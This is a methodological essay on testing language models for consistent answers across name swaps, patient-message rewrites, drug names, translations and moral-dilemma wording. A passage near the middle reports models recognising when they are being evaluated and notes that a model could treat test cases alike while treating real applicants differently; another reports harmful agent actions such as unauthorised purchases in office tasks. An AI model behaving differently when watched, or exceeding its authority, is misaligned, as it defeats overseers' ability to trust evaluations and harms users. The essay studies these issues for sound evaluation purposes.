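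A name swap also misses any difference that comes from how people write or what they ask about, because both versions in a pair use the same message and change only the name. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge this limit and cite a 2024 study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, in which GPT-4 answered less accurately when a profile described the user as having limited English or less education. A name-swap test could find no stereotypes even if people who write in imperfect English got worse answers.

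### The name test in a 2026 system card

OpenAI has since turned the study into a standard test. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, describes the test's short scripted conversations. The user says "Hi, I'm" followed by a typically male or female name, the model greets them, and the user makes a request such as "Write a fairytale." GPT-4o still rates the differences between the answers given to male and female names. The set has over 600 prompts, chosen because GPT-4o-mini's answers to them had shown high rates of bias. OpenAI describes them as ten times harder than normal traffic, so it divides the result by ten to estimate the difference expected in normal traffic.

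Dividing by ten assumes that the ratio stays the same from model to model, but the prompts reflect the weaknesses of a 2024 model. A newer model may do well on them and show bias on other requests. Some of the prompts may also have scored high partly by chance, in which case even GPT-4o-mini would look better in a rerun. A random sample of current messages would avoid both problems, though it would need to be large to detect a rate below 0.1%.

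### Are the changes to a patient's message irrelevant?

The same design can test medical advice, but changes that have no bearing on care are harder to find. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) contains short descriptions of patients in versions that differ in gender, style or format. The researchers compared how models and people changed their treatment decisions. They call these features non-clinical, but note that some forms may inadvertently hide or downplay clinical information. The table gives invented examples of the problem and how a tester could deal with it.

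| Change | Why it may matter to care | Safer version |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Pregnancy can explain abdominal pain, and some blood tests have different normal ranges | A case such as a sprained finger, where a clinician confirms that treatment is the same |
| Style | "It maybe hurts a little" suggests milder pain than "it hurts" | Both versions give the same pain score, and only remarks about other matters differ |
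| Format | A summary may leave out a symptom mentioned in a conversation | Someone lists the clinical facts in both versions and compares the lists |

Comparing the model with clinicians helps testers interpret a change in its advice. If clinicians recommend the same treatment for both versions and the model does not, the model has probably reacted to something irrelevant. If the clinicians also change their decisions, the rewrite may have altered the clinical picture, or they may share the model's bias. *The MedPerturb Dataset* cites research that links gender to disparities in treatment, so clinicians' decisions can't establish whether gender should matter in a particular case. To determine that, the tester needs a treatment guideline or an independent judgment of what each patient needs.

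*Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) found that GPT-4o's accuracy dropped when the prompt stated an outside opinion assertively, and it advises users to hedge. A specialist's confident diagnosis is evidence, so a model can sensibly give it some weight. But "My neighbour is sure it's a migraine" and "My neighbour thinks it's a migraine" are much closer to equivalent, because the neighbour's confidence is weak evidence about the illness.

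### Brand and generic drug names

Brand and generic drug names provide a more reliable test, because anyone can check in a reference work that each pair is equivalent. In 2024, Gallifant and colleagues introduced RABBITS, a benchmark that swaps brand and generic names in medical questions. The paper's title, as cited in *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?* (2025), describes language models as "surprisingly fragile to drug names". That result is for models available at the time. *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?* reports a related error, in which models relied too much on the names of Chinese drugs to work out their ingredients.

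A lower score after a swap has several possible causes. The model may not have learned that the two names refer to the same drug. It may have learned this but fail to apply it in a longer question. The original exam question may also have been in the training data, so the model could no longer rely on memorization once the text changed. To separate these causes, a tester can first ask directly which drug the brand name refers to, then use new questions that never appeared online. As a sensitivity control, the tester should also replace the drug in some questions with one that changes the correct answer.

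The name can also suggest who is asking. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of mental health recommendations, counted how often models included a brand name when they mentioned one of three drugs.

| Drug | Clinician asking | Caregiver asking | Patient asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sertraline (Zoloft) | 16.5% | 29.2% | 35.3% |
| Lisdexamfetamine (Vyvanse) | 67.1% | 84.8% | 85.0% |
| Aripiprazole (Abilify) | 13.4% | 31.1% | 36.7% |

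The audit varied who was asking and counted names in the answers, so it is not a swap test. But if patients also write "Zoloft" more often than clinicians do, a model may take the brand name as a sign that the user is a patient and explain more. The output declaration should then specify whether a simpler explanation of the same treatment counts as the same answer. It should also treat "Zoloft" and "sertraline" as equivalent in the answers.

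### Equivalence by fact and equivalence by norm

When a model gives different doses for two names of the same drug in the same form, at least one answer is wrong or incomplete. A developer can often fix this by converting both names to one standard name before the model sees them.

Personal names are different because people disagree about which differences in the answers are acceptable. Eloundou and colleagues give an argument for each side. One is that a chatbot should not adapt to a user's presumed gender or race, since a name does not reliably reveal either. The other is that adapting might make the answers more useful on average. A model might recommend an Asian restaurant to a user with an Asian-sounding name, which some users would welcome and others would resent as an assumption. OpenAI says in *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* that it wants answers tailored to users' preferences and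 that the study looked for harmful stereotypes. The declared equivalence is therefore narrower than "same answer for every name", and a low score for harmful stereotypes doesn't show that the answers were the same.

Replacing all personal names with one placeholder would stop the model from distinguishing between them, but it would also prevent the model from addressing the user by name or filling in a form. Other hints, such as a reference to a women's football team, would remain. Whoever sets the norm must also decide whether it covers those hints, and no reference work can settle that.

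### Several changes at once

A real message may contain a brand name, two spelling mistakes, a hedge and the patient's first name. Most tests change one of these features at a time. Five features that can each be present or absent give 32 combinations, and such a test covers only the original and five others.

Several changes together can have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a model's score for "see a doctor" is 3 points above its score for "stay at home", which gives "see a doctor" a probability of 95%. If each change lowers the gap by 1 point, any one of them alone reduces the probability to 88%, a drop of 7 percentage points. Three together reduce it to 50%, a drop of 45 points, which is more than twice the sum of the separate drops. At temperature 0, one or two changes would leave the advice the same, and a fourth would reverse it.

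One change can also cancel the effect of another. In the ECE example, ChatGPT's choice between education and engineering projects varied with the user's name when the prompt asked for "5" projects. When the researchers changed "5" to "some", the distribution of answers became the same for both names. A tester should therefore draw combinations of changes as they occur in real messages and compare each with the original. If one fails, the tester should then change features one at a time to find the cause.

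### From the test to everyday use

A result applies to the model and instructions tested. Eloundou and colleagues found that the model produced about twice as many harmful stereotypes when it received the same names through Memory as when it received them through the user's profile. Part of this difference may come from how the profile was presented to the model, as irrelevant to 99% of requests and with instructions to acknowledge it only when directly related. A developer could change the result by rewriting such an instruction, without changing the model.

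The effect of an instruction also differs between models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on office tasks in which a model might do something harmful, such as making an unauthorised purchase. Adding a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation lowered the rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. These tasks don't measure equal treatment, but they show that the same prompt may affect a model and its successor differently. OpenAI also warns that scores for its earlier models come from recent versions and may differ from those published at launch. The benefits office should therefore record the model version, the full instructions and the date, and repeat the test after every update.

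Models also sometimes detect that they are being tested. For the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI used another model to search Sol's written reasoning for remarks about how it would be graded or monitored. These remarks were so common in some tests, especially impossible coding tasks, that OpenAI advises treating the affected results as if the model had seen the test in training. The Astra card also lists awareness of being evaluated as a limit on what its alignment tests show. If a model detects a test because two applications differ only in the name, it could treat them alike there and still treat real applicants differently.

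Replaying real conversations makes a model less likely to recognise that it is being tested. For the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI took past conversations from users who had allowed it, removed the last answer and had the new model, Sol, write another. Sol hardly ever mentioned grading in its reasoning during these replays, though it could have recognised some tests without mentioning it. To estimate the method's own error, OpenAI also replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself. For the typical category of disallowed content, the replayed rate and the real one differed by a factor of 1.2.

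A tester could adapt the replay to names by changing the name throughout a conversation and regenerating only the last answer. This would cover later messages, which the 2024 study left out. But the transcript would still contain the earlier answers the model gave under the original name, so the test would miss any difference that built up before the last turn.

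## Translations and moral dilemmas, where the equivalence is disputed

People's answers can help a tester interpret a change in a model's answers, as with the clinicians who judged reworded patient descriptions. If careful readers also answer two versions of a question differently, either they share the model's error or the versions are not equivalent.

Suppose the benefits office sends borderline cases to two groups of clerks. One group is asked "Should we approve this application?" and approves 70% of the cases. The other is asked "Should we refuse this application?" and approves only 55%. The clerks may tend to agree with whatever a question proposes, which would be an error. But they may also take the second question as a sign that a colleague has already found a reason to refuse. In that case their answers are reasonable, because the wording gave them relevant information.

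The office can test both explanations. It can show clerks both questions about the same case side by side. If most of them correct one of their answers, the difference was an error by their own standards. It can also tell the clerks that a program picks the wording at random. If the gap closes, the wording had carried information. The office needs a repeat baseline here too, because a clerk may answer the same question about a borderline case differently a week later.

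### Human scores on problems with a known answer

When two questions are logically equivalent, a human baseline can show how hard the wording is, but it can't disprove the equivalence. For example, *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs "Is it true that cats are mammals?" with a version that contains two negations. The second question is harder to read, but anyone who answers it with "no" is wrong. The study used 350 families of logically equivalent questions and found that negation caused more inconsistency in models than plain rephrasing did.

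In *InvariantBench*, Wasi, Khan and colleagues gave 15 models 1,200 reasoning problems, each in four equivalent forms. Rewriting the problems lowered accuracy by 1% to 5% for strong models and by more than 10 percentage points for smaller ones. Full consistency was below 5% for most models, above 48% for the best systems and above 98% for people.

In their abstract, Wasi and colleagues do not explain how they obtained the human figure of 98%. They do not give the number of participants or problems, or say whether each person saw all four forms. Someone who sees all four in one sitting may recognise the problem and repeat their first answer, which a model cannot do if it receives each form in a separate conversation. If several people voted on each answer, the vote would hide individual slips. The figure would also be imprecise if there were few problems. For example, consistency on 49 of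 50 problems gives 98%, with a 95% confidence interval from 89% to 99.9%. Until these details are known, the 98% is weak evidence about how people and models compare.

The models' consistency scores also depend on their accuracy, as with the reworded theorems in *FormInv*. If all four forms of a problem have the same correct answer, a model that is fully consistent on only 5% of problems gets at least one form wrong in each of the others, or at least about 24% of all the texts. Some of the gap between models and people may therefore come from problems that the models cannot solve in any wording.

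### A model that checks its own translations

Translations have no formal check like the ones for theorems and programs. A proposal called language equivariance tries to manage without one. It starts from the intuition that a person who speaks English and German should have the same moral beliefs in both languages. To see whether a model does, the tester takes four steps:

1. Ask the model a question in English, such as "Should I report my colleague?"
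2. Have the model translate the question into German.
3. Ask the model the German question.
4. Compare the answers. "Yes" should become "ja", and "no" should become "nein". If the answers are longer, ask the model whether each is a reasonable translation of the other.

In the notation f(g·x) = ρ(g)f(x), g translates the question and ρ(g) translates the answer. The hope is that questions that pass the test reveal the meaning of the model's answers, independently of their wording.

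The weakness is that the model supplies the answers, the translation and, for longer answers, the comparison, so its errors can agree with each other. Suppose the English question is "Is it true that a doctor must not tell an employer about a patient's illness?" English speakers learning German often translate "must not" as "muss nicht", which means "need not". A model that made this mistake would ask in German whether the doctor is allowed to keep quiet. The right answer to both questions is yes, so the model would pass the test even though the questions differ.

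The same mistranslation can also make a consistent model fail. A model should answer no to "Is it true that guests must not leave a party early?" and yes to "Is it true that guests need not leave a party early?" The tester would mistake the translation error for a moral contradiction.

A tester can remove most of these problems by having a person translate the questions and a bilingual reader compare the answers. Each question should go into a new conversation so the model cannot copy its earlier answer. The test also needs a repeat baseline, and some questions whose answer is clearly no, to catch a model that always answers yes.

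### The language of the question and the language of reasoning

Even with a perfect translation, a changed verdict does not show which step caused the change. The model may have understood the Chinese text differently, or it may have reasoned differently because it wrote its reasoning in Chinese. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) separated these two explanations by testing all four combinations of English and Chinese stories with English and Chinese reasoning.

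The study used 847 stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict, and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese collection of moral questions. Language models translated the stories. The researchers compared embeddings of the originals and translations, and two native Chinese speakers checked a sample. Of the 13 models, all from 2025 or earlier, nine completed all four combinations. Two others did not reason in Chinese when instructed to, and two produced no separate reasoning.

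In one story, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents when the story and the model's reasoning were both in English, but supported them when both were in Chinese. When the two languages differed, the verdict followed the language of the reasoning.

To measure the effect over all stories, let Y(s, t) be the share of storytellers whom the model blames when the story is in language s and the reasoning is in language t. The effect of the reasoning language is

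½ ( |Y(EN, CN) − Y(EN, EN)| + |Y(CN, CN) − Y(CN, EN)| )

The effect of the story language is calculated the same way, with the roles of the two languages swapped. On the Reddit stories, changing the reasoning language moved the share of storytellers blamed by an average of 7.16 percentage points, while changing the story language moved it by 3.46. On the Chinese stories, the averages were 6.88 and 3.34.

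Li and colleagues' counts of changed verdicts don't support their conclusion that the instability comes mainly from how models produce their reasoning. For each model, they report the number of verdicts that changed with the reasoning language divided by the number that changed with the story language. Averaged over the nine models, this ratio is 0.97 on the Reddit stories and 0.80 on the Chinese ones, so the story language changed at least as many verdicts as the reasoning language did.

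The two results are compatible because Y counts only net changes, so harsher and more lenient verdicts cancel out. The reasoning language seems to shift verdicts more consistently in one direction, but both effects matter to anyone who wants verdicts to match across the two languages.

Other features of the experiment make the cause of the shift uncertain. The instruction to reason in Chinese described the model as a native Chinese speaker, so the model may have been playing a character. Compliance with the instruction to reason in English about Chinese stories ranged from 0% to 97% across models. With only the compliant models included, the ratio between the two net shifts on the Chinese stories fell from about 2 to 1.62. Reasoning in Chinese was also shorter, and shorter reasoning went with more lenient verdicts. Each model ran only once per condition, at temperature 0, so there was no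 baseline for how much verdicts vary when the same input is repeated.

The study compares how leniently models and people judge. Reddit users blamed the storyteller in 53.6% of the cases, and the models did so in 39.6% on average. Nobody gave the same people both language versions, so these figures don't show how often people's verdicts change when a case is translated. Li and colleagues acknowledge that bilingual people's moral judgments also depend on language, citing a 2014 study by Costa and colleagues in which people made more utilitarian choices in a foreign language. This dependence on language could be an error that people and models share. To find out, a researcher could show bilingual participants both of their answers and ask whether they stand by the difference.

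### Questionnaires and trolley problems

Translation errors are less likely when professionals have translated the questions and survey researchers have used them. In *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026) took questions about values from a large European survey in eight languages. They asked whether a model behaves like one person who speaks many languages or like a crowd of people who each speak one. They gave 10 questions to more than thirty openly available models, most of them from 2024, and 14 more to the seven most consistent models.

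Each question had five possible answers, usually ranging from strong agreement to strong disagreement. The researchers used every order of the answers, two kinds of answer symbol and three ways of ending the prompt. With eight languages, this makes 120 × 2 × 3 × 8 = 5,760 versions of each question. The most consistent model, Llama 3.1 70B, gave its most common answer to a question in 59% of the versions on average. Merging the answers into agree, neutral and disagree raised this share to only 77%.

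Language caused only part of this variation. Labat and colleagues calculated mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For Llama 3.1 70B, the order of the options gave 0.211 bits of information about the answer, and the language gave 0.187. For Qwen2.5-72B, the figures were 0.238 for order and 0.276 for language. Researchers who ask each question in only one order could therefore mistake an effect of order for a difference between languages.

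The researchers conclude that models fit neither description, since they gave the same answers in all eight languages on some questions and stable but language-specific answers on others. Translation could still explain some of these differences, if a word in one question has a stronger connotation in Czech than in French. The original survey answers cannot rule this out, because Czech and French respondents may really disagree. A better check would randomly assign bilingual people to answer in one language or the other. A difference between the two groups would point to the translation or to an effect of language on the respondents.

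*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) used answers from people in different countries. These came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected about 40 million answers about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The researchers wrote 460 such choices, machine-translated them into 107 languages and presented the two options in both orders. They tested 19 models, all now old.

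They described each model by six preferences: how often it spared people over pets, more lives over fewer, women over men, the young over the old, the fit over the less fit, and high status over low. The misalignment score is the distance between this vector and the human one:

MIS = ‖p(human) − p(model)‖

The score ranges from 0 to √6, or about 2.45. Only three models, all from the Llama 3 family, scored below 0.6 overall. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.38 in Chinese, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish. For most models, the score had no clear relation to how many people speak a language.

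An inconsistent model can still get a low score. If 80% of people would spare the younger person, a model that always does so is 0.2 away from them on this preference, while one that spares the younger person in four out of five scenarios, for no good reason, matches them exactly. The human percentage reflects disagreement between people, but a model can match it only by varying its own answers. GPT-4o mini had the worst score partly because it almost always chose the same side.

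Differences between languages should also be compared with differences within one language. Jin and colleagues had two Llama models answer five paraphrases of the prompt in 14 languages, and two paraphrases in the same language led to the same choice only 81% of the time.

### Should the answer follow local norms?

Even an exact translation of a question may call for a different answer. The case for this is strongest where customs vary. Countries differ on whether a guest should bring a gift or who should pay for dinner, and a user's language is a clue to where they live. Moral views also vary between countries. Jin and colleagues note that most tests of moral judgment are in English and mainly reflect American values, so a model that gives everyone the same verdict may be applying one country's norms to the rest.

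The main argument against letting verdicts vary by language is that language is a poor guide to which norms apply. Spanish is the main language of many countries with different laws and customs, and a Chinese speaker in Munich lives under German law. Li and colleagues object most to the unpredictability, because users get different verdicts without knowing it. Two members of a bilingual family could ask about the same quarrel in different languages and each be told they are right. A majority view may also be wrong. Jin and colleagues caution that their human data describe what people chose, not what a system should do.

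The argument for local norms supports adapting to the user's country, for which language is only a proxy. A tester can separate the two by stating the country, for example by asking about a dispute between neighbours in Germany and the same dispute in Turkey, each in both German and Turkish. If the answer follows the stated country in both languages, the model is adapting to place. If it changes with the language while the country stays the same, local norms don't explain the difference. Both sides could therefore accept the narrower declaration that translations are equivalent when the text states which country's norms apply. The benefits office already meets this condition, since its eligibility rule is the same whatever language Maria Keller uses.

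### The word "no" in moral questions

The dispute about equivalence also arises within one language. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) first compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. Where a moral rule conflicted with costs and benefits, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. A second study with 474 people found this again. According to the preprint, all the models except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", a bias that people did not show, so the wording of the question could change the advice about the same physical action.

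Calling a preference for inaction an error assumes that causing a harm and allowing it are equivalent when the outcome is the same. Many moral philosophers reject this assumption, and people lean towards inaction too, so comparing the models with people cannot settle whether the models are wrong. Calling the yes-no bias an error requires only the much weaker assumption that someone who answers yes to "Do you approve?" should answer no to "Do you oppose?", whatever their moral views.

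*The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (Huang, 2026) investigated what this bias consists of. When a question ends with "answer yes or no", "no" is a particular word, the last option listed, and a rejection of what the question proposes. A model could favor "no" for any of these reasons, and repeating the question cannot show which.

Huang used 20 dilemmas, 19 of them taken word for word from the earlier study, and varied three features in every combination:

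- The question asks whether the model approves of the action or opposes it. A moral view should reverse the answer, so averaging over both questions cancels the view and leaves any general lean towards yes or no.
- The options appear as "yes or no" or as "no or yes".
- The answers are the words "yes" and "no" or other labels such as A and B. The letter that stands for yes also varies.

The lean is the share of yes answers minus the share of no answers, averaged over the approve and oppose questions. If w is the effect of the word and o the effect of the first position, the lean is w + o when "yes" comes first and w − o when "no" comes first. Half the sum of these two leans is w, and half their difference is o. The table shows the results for two Claude models, and its last column is calculated from the others. Negative numbers mean a lean towards "no" or, in the second column, towards the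 last option.

| Model | Pull of order | Pull of the word | Lean, "yes" first | Lean, "no" first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | −0.18 | −0.14 | −0.32 | +0.04 |
| Sonnet 4.6, extended reasoning | −0.10 | −0.11 | −0.21 | −0.01 |
| Haiku 4.5 | −0.33 | −0.53 | −0.86 | −0.20 |
| Haiku 4.5, extended reasoning | −0.12 | −0.27 | −0.39 | −0.15 |

Sonnet leaned clearly towards "no" with the options in the usual order, but the lean almost disappeared when the order was reversed, because the two biases nearly cancelled. GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models leaned by no more than 0.04 in either direction.

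After this step, "no" still means rejecting what the question proposes. If the answers are the letters A and B instead, a model biased toward rejecting should choose whichever letter stands for no. Huang found almost no such preference in the Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Six of the seven 95% intervals included zero, and the estimate for the exception was −0.02. He concludes that the bias depends on the printed answer rather than the verdict it expresses.

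The evidence is weaker for Haiku, which had the largest bias to explain. Without extended reasoning, its estimated pull towards rejection was −0.16, with an interval from −0.36 to 0.04. The interval includes zero, so it does not show a preference, but it is too wide to pass an equivalence test with any reasonably small tolerance. Haiku also refused to answer in 28% of the yes-or-no trials, and Huang excluded these refusals. The conclusion also does not extend to Nemotron, a small openly available model, which had a pull of 0.26 towards accepting what the question proposed, even with the letters.

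Huang's second argument is that the models' moral views were fairly stable when he asked for a rating. He varied the wording, the direction of the scale and whether the model rated the action or its opposite, then converted the ratings to a scale from −1 to 1. For the Claude, GPT and Gemini models, the standard deviation across equivalent forms was 0.12 to 0.21. When the models chose between two courses of action instead of answering yes or no, the lean stayed below 0.1.

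A rating near zero can still produce very different yes-or-no answers. Huang models the probability that the answer supports the action as

P = σ((θ ± m) / s)

where σ is the logistic function, θ is the model's rating, m is the pull of the format and s describes how sharply the answer depends on the rating. For Sonnet, the pull of order was about 0.13, and s was roughly 0.15. If θ is 0, reversing the order moves the probability between 30% and 70%. If θ is 0.6, it moves only between 96% and 99%. A test made up of easy dilemmas would therefore miss most of the bias.

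These results explain how such a bias can arise, but they do not prove what caused it in the earlier study, which used older models. On one of Cheung and colleagues' original wordings, Sonnet's lean was only −0.12, and it vanished when Huang balanced the order. However, *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* independently supports an effect of format. It reports that models gave more negative answers to binary questions than on a continuous scale, both for value statements and when rating the sentiment of texts, which requires no moral judgment.

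Word preferences also affect the language equivariance test. In Huang's experiments, a small Qwen model had almost no preference between "yes" and "no" in English but preferred "nein" in German (−0.67). On a close question, it might answer "yes" in English and "nein" in German even if its moral view is the same in both. A tester can avoid this by asking for ratings in both languages or by having the model choose between two described actions.

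Huang calculates from the earlier data that changing the frame moved people's choices by about 12 percentage points on average, so wording did affect people, though it didn't bias them towards "no" in particular. Each person also answered only once, so an even split may come from people with firm but opposite views or from people who would change their minds.

*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) gave models exactly the questions that people had answered. The texts are identical, but they may measure different things in models and in people. If the format affects models more than people, part of the gap between their answers comes from the format. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to change models' answers, and for this reason they reject earlier conclusions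 about models' moral views. A fair comparison would give both people and models every combination of wording, order and labels, and would ask some of the people twice.
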